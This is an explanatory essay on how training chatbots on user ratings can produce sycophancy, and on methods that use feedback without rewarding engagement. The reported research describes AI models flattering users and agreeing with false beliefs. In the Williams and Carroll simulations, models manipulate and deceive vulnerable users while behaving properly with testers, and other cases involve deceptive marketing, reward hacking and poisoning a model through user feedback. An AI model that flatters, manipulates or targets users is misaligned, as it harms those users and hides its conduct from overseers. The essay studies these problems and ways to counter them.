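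Some users changed their minds after later experience. The thumbs-up rate fell below the baseline when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments against their own values. This is partly because the researchers looked for expressions of regret, and users who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Waiting longer before asking for feedback might therefore catch advice that users came to regret, such as a bad break-up message, but miss false beliefs that they still held.

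Many studies of sycophancy ignore that agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an AI grader on three collections of human choices between answers to judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

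| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and the most common result in all three collections was a tie. Much of the preference appears where the user was right. But visitors to Chatbot Arena, the closest of the three to a live product, strongly favoured agreeable answers to bad moral claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred answers that challenged such claims. How much people reward agreement seems to depend on who is judging, what they were asked to do and what the conversation is about.

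### When does training amplify agreement?

Suppose a user wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds. Before reinforcement learning, some of the model's possible answers agree and others correct the mistake. Let p be the probability of an agreeing answer. In the formula used earlier for GPT-4o, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and M_correct the average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

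p(1 − p)(M_agree − M_correct) / (p·M_agree + (1 − p)·M_correct).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived an equivalent formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Only the difference M_agree − M_correct can be negative in this formula, so if the original model gives both kinds of answer, agreement becomes more common exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. With weak optimisation, this happens when agreeing answers have a higher average reward, but with strong optimisation, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average.

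For example, suppose that 30% of the model's answers agree with the user and the rest correct the user. Every correction gets a reward of 0.2. One in ten agreeing answers is so warm and well written that it gets 1, and the others get 0, so agreeing answers average only 0.1. With β = 1, training lowers agreement slightly, to 29%. With β = 0.2, training raises agreement to 71% because it gives much more weight to the rare high-scoring answers. A developer could therefore see that corrections earn more on average and still train a sycophantic model.

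Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model already sure of the facts is harder to shift. If only 1% of its answers agreed at first, the same rewards with β = 0.2 would raise that share to about 5.5%.

Shapira and colleagues trace the rewards back to people's choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If P is the probability that people prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair, the relevant quantity is the average, over all such pairs, of

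log(P / (1 − P)).

If the reward model can reproduce people's preferences exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average reward when the average log-odds that people prefer them is above zero. Agreeing answers can therefore win most pairs and still get the lower average reward. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 10% of the time in a tenth. The average log-odds is then about −0.04, because people's strong preference against the agreeing answer in the tenth pair outweighs their slight preference for it in the other nine.

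The researchers also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the number of candidate answers grew, choosing the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers score higher.

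Reward models trained on live ratings might be worse than these public ones. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people with a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Users who click thumbs-up are rating answers to their own prompts, whereas InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to other people's. The researchers haven't tested the conjecture. The Chatbot Arena result on bad moral claims is consistent with it, but Arena also differs from the other two collections in many other ways.

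Companies don't have to use raw ratings as the reward, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the choice matters. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model (a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 invented conversations, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. The model didn't favour these replies as strongly as users' ratings might lead one to expect, but it also did little to screen them out.

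Some of the replies that counted as disempowering look fairly harmless. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hadn't eaten by early afternoon asked the assistant to "just decide for me". Both answers told the user to eat and then go back to work. The preference model scored the one that issued firm instructions at 0.84 and the one that ended by asking what sounded more doable at −0.14. Someone in that state could reasonably prefer the firm instructions. Sharma and colleagues accept that users' preferences may partly reflect a real wish to defer, and found that the AI grader they used to classify the replies was inconsistent.

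### Models that were sycophantic already

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic just before that training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, Perez measures how often it agrees with the user's stated opinions, and ELEPHANT measures how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the scores in percent, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

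| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
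| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. The big increases in ELEPHANT scores had already appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate example answers. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on Perez, came after preference training, in a stage that used verifiable rewards.

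Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly training examples activated a direction in each model's internal activity that was associated with sycophancy. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data activated it more than the rejected ones did, so this data put some pressure on the models towards sycophancy. But the fine-tuning stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four datasets that scored highest on this measure in each family all came from that stage.

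These findings are consistent with the condition that Shapira and colleagues derived. By that condition, preference training can lower sycophancy when the rewards favour corrections, and it should have little effect when a model already agrees nearly all the time. SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions in 91.8% of cases before preference training, which left little room for an increase.

The result has two large gaps. First, larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so the small models may have imitated sycophancy that preference training had produced in the larger ones. Second, none of the three families learned from live product ratings. Yang and colleagues give good reason to doubt that preference training is always the main source of sycophancy, but their experiment doesn't rule out that a reward like the one OpenAI built from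 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks could cause it.

A developer can also make a model more sycophantic without any human ratings. Some companies have one model write a marking scheme, or rubric, and use it to score another model's answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values that AI systems express in conversation and picked 20, including empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on pairs of rubrics that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that played them down.

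The effect is modest, and the researchers chose the values because they expected them to cause problems. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment still matters for companies that want to avoid users' biases by replacing user ratings with written standards, since an instruction to be supportive can reintroduce some of the same bias.

User data can make a model more sycophantic even if nobody trains on the data. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. It also rose after an earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality, even when the conversation was someone else's, but fell slightly after a long stretch of analytical text. A chatbot's memory feature could therefore make it more sycophantic towards the users it has stored the most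 information about.

### Approval, engagement and manipulation

A sycophantic model may increase engagement just because people enjoy sycophancy. Showing that a model has learned to pursue engagement would require evidence that it also does other things that keep people talking, such as stretching out a task or discouraging someone from leaving. The evidence would be even stronger if the model did these things only with people who kept talking as a result.

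Researchers have produced something close to engagement-seeking models in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

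Even such a small group can be enough. Suppose a manipulative answer raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.5. A model that manipulated everybody would lose 0.48 per conversation on average. A model that can tell the two groups apart gains an average of 0.01 by manipulating only the vulnerable users, and training can reinforce a small gain if it is consistent. The behaviour is also easy to miss. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and a tester who behaved like an ordinary user would never see it.

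Two safeguards, continued safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some of these simulations but backfired in others, where the models learned subtler forms of manipulation. The experiments used 2024 models, and the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. The results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but they do not measure how often this happens with real people. The models were also rewarded for approval within the conversation rather than for getting users to return.

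In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied engagement more directly by training models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, political candidates and writers of social media posts. On the social media task, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. On the sales task, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. This happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Here too, other language models played the audience, and they may be easier to fool than people or fooled by different things.

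The clearest test on real users is an old one from Chai, a company that runs a companion chatbot app. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour. The chatbot wrote several replies, and the reward model picked one to send. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of users who kept coming back, by more than 30%.

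So a company that sets out to increase engagement can do it, even with GPT-J, a language model that was weak by the standards of 2023. But Chai chose engagement as the goal, so this isn't a case of a model drifting towards it after training on approval. Chai also left the language model's weights unchanged in this test and increased engagement by selecting among replies. Longer conversations on an entertainment app aren't necessarily bad for people, either. Some of the gain may have come from characters being less dull, and the experiment didn't measure users' welfare.

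Meta has trained a model on user approval in a live product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicted whether a user would give an answer a "love" reaction. Meta combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live A/B tests, the model trained on these combined rewards received 28% more love reactions. The researchers also encountered reward hacking and had to balance the rewards carefully.

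This is good evidence that training on approval gets more approval from real users. It is much weaker evidence about engagement, because a love reaction is closer to a thumbs-up than to a return visit. A model can get more love reactions by being more useful, being warmer or flattering people, and the number of reactions doesn't show which of these happened.

Other evidence from deployed chatbots consists mostly of correlations. Sharma and colleagues compared each subject's monthly share of rated Claude conversations with its monthly rate of disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. With only about 14 months of data, the mental health figure is weak evidence that people are drawn to such conversations, because two things that both rise over a year will correlate even if neither causes the other.

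In *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions or gave them grand significance. These replies may have kept people talking, but the people with the strongest delusions may also have written the most and been the most likely to prompt such replies.

Much of the public discussion fills this gap by reasoning from companies' incentives. For example, The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* summarised the New York Times's reporting on GPT-4o as saying that OpenAI had optimised the model specifically for maximum engagement. The published accounts of its training don't make a claim that strong. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, is more careful, treating risks that people have inferred from product incentives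 as hypotheses to test and separating them from harms that researchers have observed.

Recommenders are a partial precedent, since Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected political posts that users said they didn't prefer. But companies build such ranking systems to predict engagement, whereas a chatbot trained on approval would have to learn to seek it. To find out whether that happens, a developer would have to run a randomised test for several months, with and without user ratings in the reward, and measure more than how often people came back. The most informative cases would be those where a good answer ends the conversation, such as when a user says goodbye, has already solved the problem, or would do better to call a friend. No major chatbot company has published a test like this.

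## Can user feedback be used without rewarding engagement?

A developer can learn a lot from its users without training a model to win their approval. For example, the developer can ask for ratings later, check results directly, or treat a complaint as a reason to look for a mistake. Each method has drawbacks, and most of the evidence comes from simulations and small models.

### Asking after the outcome is known

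A shopper who needs an 8K television will be pleased to hear that a cheap one is 8K, and will stay pleased until it arrives. A developer that asks for a rating at the end of the chat rewards the false claim. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed asking later. Waiting for real purchases would be slow and could harm people, so their method simulates the outcome:

1. The chatbot advises a customer, who decides whether to buy.
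2. A model predicts what happens next, without taking the chatbot's advice into account.
3. An evaluator learns the outcome and then rates the advice.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these ratings.

The prediction in step 2 may be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve it by exaggerating, so training no longer rewards exaggeration.

In the simulations, a language model played the customers. Training on immediate ratings made the customers more satisfied while their true utility fell below zero. Utility is 0 for a customer who buys nothing and −1 for one who buys an unsuitable product. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 gives a utility of 0.8.

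The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so an ordinary thumbs-up button would not have told them apart.

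The shop was an easy case because the researchers gave each customer a requirement and knew every product's features. Advice about a marriage can't be checked this way, and a model used to predict the advice's effects could pass its own errors on to the chatbot. A company could instead ask real users to rate the advice a week later, but Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

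### Rewarding results

When a program can check the result, such as whether a booking was changed, a developer may not need a user's rating. In Kongsilp's shopping simulation, training on true outcomes was far more reliable than training on customers' reactions.

This method misses anything the check doesn't measure. Cursor's agent learned to avoid risky edits because its reward didn't penalise missing code, and an assistant rewarded only for the booking might ask the customer too many questions. The developer would have to measure these problems too.

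Many requests have no checkable result. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept immediate preferences as a reasonable goal for summarising, coding and finding information, where they think people can judge an answer quickly. This holds somewhat less well for coding, since users can easily miss a security flaw. They worry mainly about advice on relationships, habits and difficult decisions, where a pleasant answer can do harm after the conversation ends.

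### Using complaints to find errors

Developers can use complaints to find answers to check, then use a test or written standard to determine what those answers should have been. If a user says a formula counts unpaid invoices, the developer can run it to see whether it does. If a user complains that the chatbot won't confirm that their neighbours are spying on them, the developer would find that the chatbot's answer met the written standard and make no change.

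Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide some evidence that complaints help with the first step. Their small model repaired 43% of planted errors without a complaint and 78% with one. The complaints also explained how to fix the error, so the gain doesn't come only from knowing where it was.

Deciding who is right is harder. Gemini 3 Flash compared the small model's corrected answers with its failed ones. It chose the corrected answer 88% of the time on problems the small model could fix unaided, but 72% of the time on problems that model could fix only with the user's complaint. AI checkers are therefore less reliable on the errors where users help most, and a company would need experts to check many of them.

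Some complaints also result from an unclear question. In one set of chat logs, Liu and colleagues found that requests that drew feedback, positive or negative, tended to be less specific. In those cases, the right correction may be for the model to ask what the person meant. Users who enjoy a flattering answer won't complain about it, so this method needs a separate search for failures that users like.

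### Caps and vetoes

A developer that keeps user ratings in the reward can limit their weight. In the earlier example of the would-be candle seller, a weight of 0.5 would keep the agreeable answer to about 8% of replies.

But suppose the main reward favours candour by only 0.1 instead of 0.4, as it might on a personal question that the written standard barely covers. The same weight would then produce the agreeable answer 62% of the time. A fixed cap therefore gives the least protection when the main reward only slightly favours candour. A very low cap would protect more cases, but it would also discard the information in users' ratings about clarity and tone.

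A veto requires an answer to meet a minimum standard before other preferences count. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a veto to the other people the advice could affect. Suppose a busy researcher asks whether to have AI write their reviews of conference papers. The model identifies the people affected as the papers' authors, the organiser responsible for the reviews and the researcher's partner. It writes ten answers, and a frozen copy of the model judges whether the user and each of these people would accept each answer. Training then favours answers that everyone would accept over answers that someone would veto.

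The table shows the results on conflicts and requests for advice.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a stated plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sides with a user whom Reddit judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both people when each tells their own side | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Gap from human endorsement rates on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

The first row probably overstates the change, because it counts only answers that explicitly endorse or criticise the plan. One model, Qwen3-8B, took an explicit position in 16% of its answers before training and 86% afterwards. If the rates in the table applied to that model, its explicit endorsements fell only from about 5% to 3% of all answers, and the main change was that it criticised plans much more often. The added criticism is still useful, since people may read silence as approval.

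The trained model also blamed more of the users whom Reddit had judged not at fault. The method requires generating many answers per request, although data made with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked on a 32-billion-parameter one. The simulated people may reflect the model's stereotypes. In Williams and Carroll's simulations, using a model to filter out bad answers sometimes led to subtler manipulation. This kind of veto also does little when the advice affects only the user, such as when someone wants praise for a grand theory of physics.

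### Testing for sycophancy without rewarding stubbornness

The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode can detect when users like a model because it flatters or agrees with them. But if a test measures only how often a model gives in to users, a model that never changes its answer, even when the user is right, will get a perfect score.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) measured both sides of this problem in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure, and a good model should keep its answer. When the model had answered wrongly, the user gave it a note with supporting evidence, and a good model should change its answer.

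Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced unjustified changes to its answers by 33 percentage points on a fact-checking dataset. It also reduced justified corrections by 49 to 54 points, depending on how the user presented the evidence. The researchers found that the two behaviours relied on many of the same parts of the models, which may explain why suppressing one often suppressed the other.

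The tradeoff isn't inevitable. Training the same model on both skills reduced unjustified changes by 26 points and increased justified corrections by 1 to 10 points. But joint training failed to improve both skills in 7 of the 16 pairings of four models with four datasets. A launch test should therefore include both users who are right and users who are wrong. It should also include some users who were not at fault in a conflict, to catch a model that has become too critical.

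### Measuring whether people are better off

OpenAI promised to emphasise long-term satisfaction but didn't say how it would measure it. Return visits are easy to count over many months, but they are a poor measure of users' welfare. Suppose two chatbots each advise 100 people who are anxious about a relationship. The first helps 60 of them settle the matter, and 30 return with the same worry next month. The second reassures everyone but helps only 10 settle the matter, and 70 return. The second chatbot has higher retention even though it helped fewer people settle their worry. Measuring retention over a year wouldn't solve the problem, because dependence can last that long too.

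Anderson and colleagues want chatbot companies to offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

To measure a chatbot's effects on its users, companies would ask volunteers about regret, progress towards goals or life satisfaction days or weeks after they used it. If a new version raised life satisfaction by as small an amount as 0.02 standard deviations, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A large chatbot company could run that trial, but the result wouldn't show which of a person's many conversations had helped. General wellbeing scales are therefore better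 for comparing versions than for training on individual answers.

The cheapest proposed training signal scores replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A company could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive signal compares whole conversations by whether people later regretted them.

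The proposal includes no experiment showing that any of it works. Critics may object that follow-up questions invade privacy, or that the company would be imposing its own idea of a good life. Letting users choose a coach and overrule the chatbot partly answers the second objection, but then the people who most enjoy being agreed with may be the least likely to choose one.

### Who gives the feedback

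Another problem with methods that rely on ratings is that few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 users of a coding assistant over nine weeks and found thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of roughly 36,000 turns. The researchers could assess about two thirds of conversations from follow-up messages, but they had to infer what the user felt.

Some people seem to rate answers habitually. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users, and 53% of the 400 who had used the thumbs buttons said they used them at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. People may overstate how often they do this, but a small group could still supply many of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues suspect that Claude's ratings over-represent very good and very bad conversations.

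Differences in how often users rate answers can make an unpopular style look popular. Suppose 10% of users love a flattering style and rate 5% of its answers, while the other 90% mildly dislike it and rate 0.5%. About 53% of the ratings will be positive. Collecting more ratings in the same way won't help, but asking a random sample of users would if enough of them replied.

Open feedback also attracts bad-faith users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments on small models that feedback from one ordinary user could change what a model told everyone, including by adding false claims. Scores on a general benchmark barely moved, so routine tests could miss the change. Companies can reduce the risk by limiting any one account's influence and checking claims before training on them.

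### What the company earns from another conversation

A company is more likely to adopt these methods if it doesn't lose money when people use the product less. Suppose a conversation costs 2 cents to run. If subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, each extra conversation costs the company 2 cents. If advertising brings in 3 cents per conversation, the company gains 1 cent, and if it charges users 5 cents per conversation, it gains 3. If it charges for each finished task, an extra conversation about the same task costs it 2 cents.

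Advertising in ChatGPT is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced tests of ads on the free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that ads would not influence answers and that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The promise doesn't mention return visits, which OpenAI has said it monitors. By 31 August, annualised ad revenue had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Ads still bring in only about a fortieth of the company's annualised revenue.

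Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads clearly separated from a chatbot's answers give a company a reason to increase time spent and return visits, when the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic benefits from this argument because it sells an ad-free rival to ChatGPT, but the arithmetic supports it, since more time and more visits let a company show more ads.

The economic model in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) implies that a company should show an ad only when the immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer, which includes keeping users and turning them into subscribers. This discourages annoying ads but not flattery, which can also keep users.

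Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, find that a moderate limit on advertising can leave consumers better off than no limit or a ban, because ads help pay for better service on cheap plans. They assume that users know how much the service is worth to them, so their model can't represent someone who values a chatbot because it misleads them. Ji and colleagues also cite a survey in which 27% of 1,000 US users said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. Advertising could therefore raise a company's revenue from its users but reduce how much it learns from them.

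Subscriptions don't remove the incentive either, because the company needs subscribers to keep renewing. The sycophantic GPT-4o update came out in April 2025, well before ChatGPT carried ads. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling with cancellations. Both problems give a company reason to value users' attachment to its chatbot, even when it isn't good for them.

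Businesses that pay by usage have reason to watch their costs, but the seller still earns more when a task takes longer. OpenAI's listed sources of revenue include usage-based access to its models but no fee for results. Charging for results instead would remove the reward for dragging out a task, though someone would have to judge whether the model had succeeded. If users did this, the seller could still collect the fee when the model made poor work look finished.
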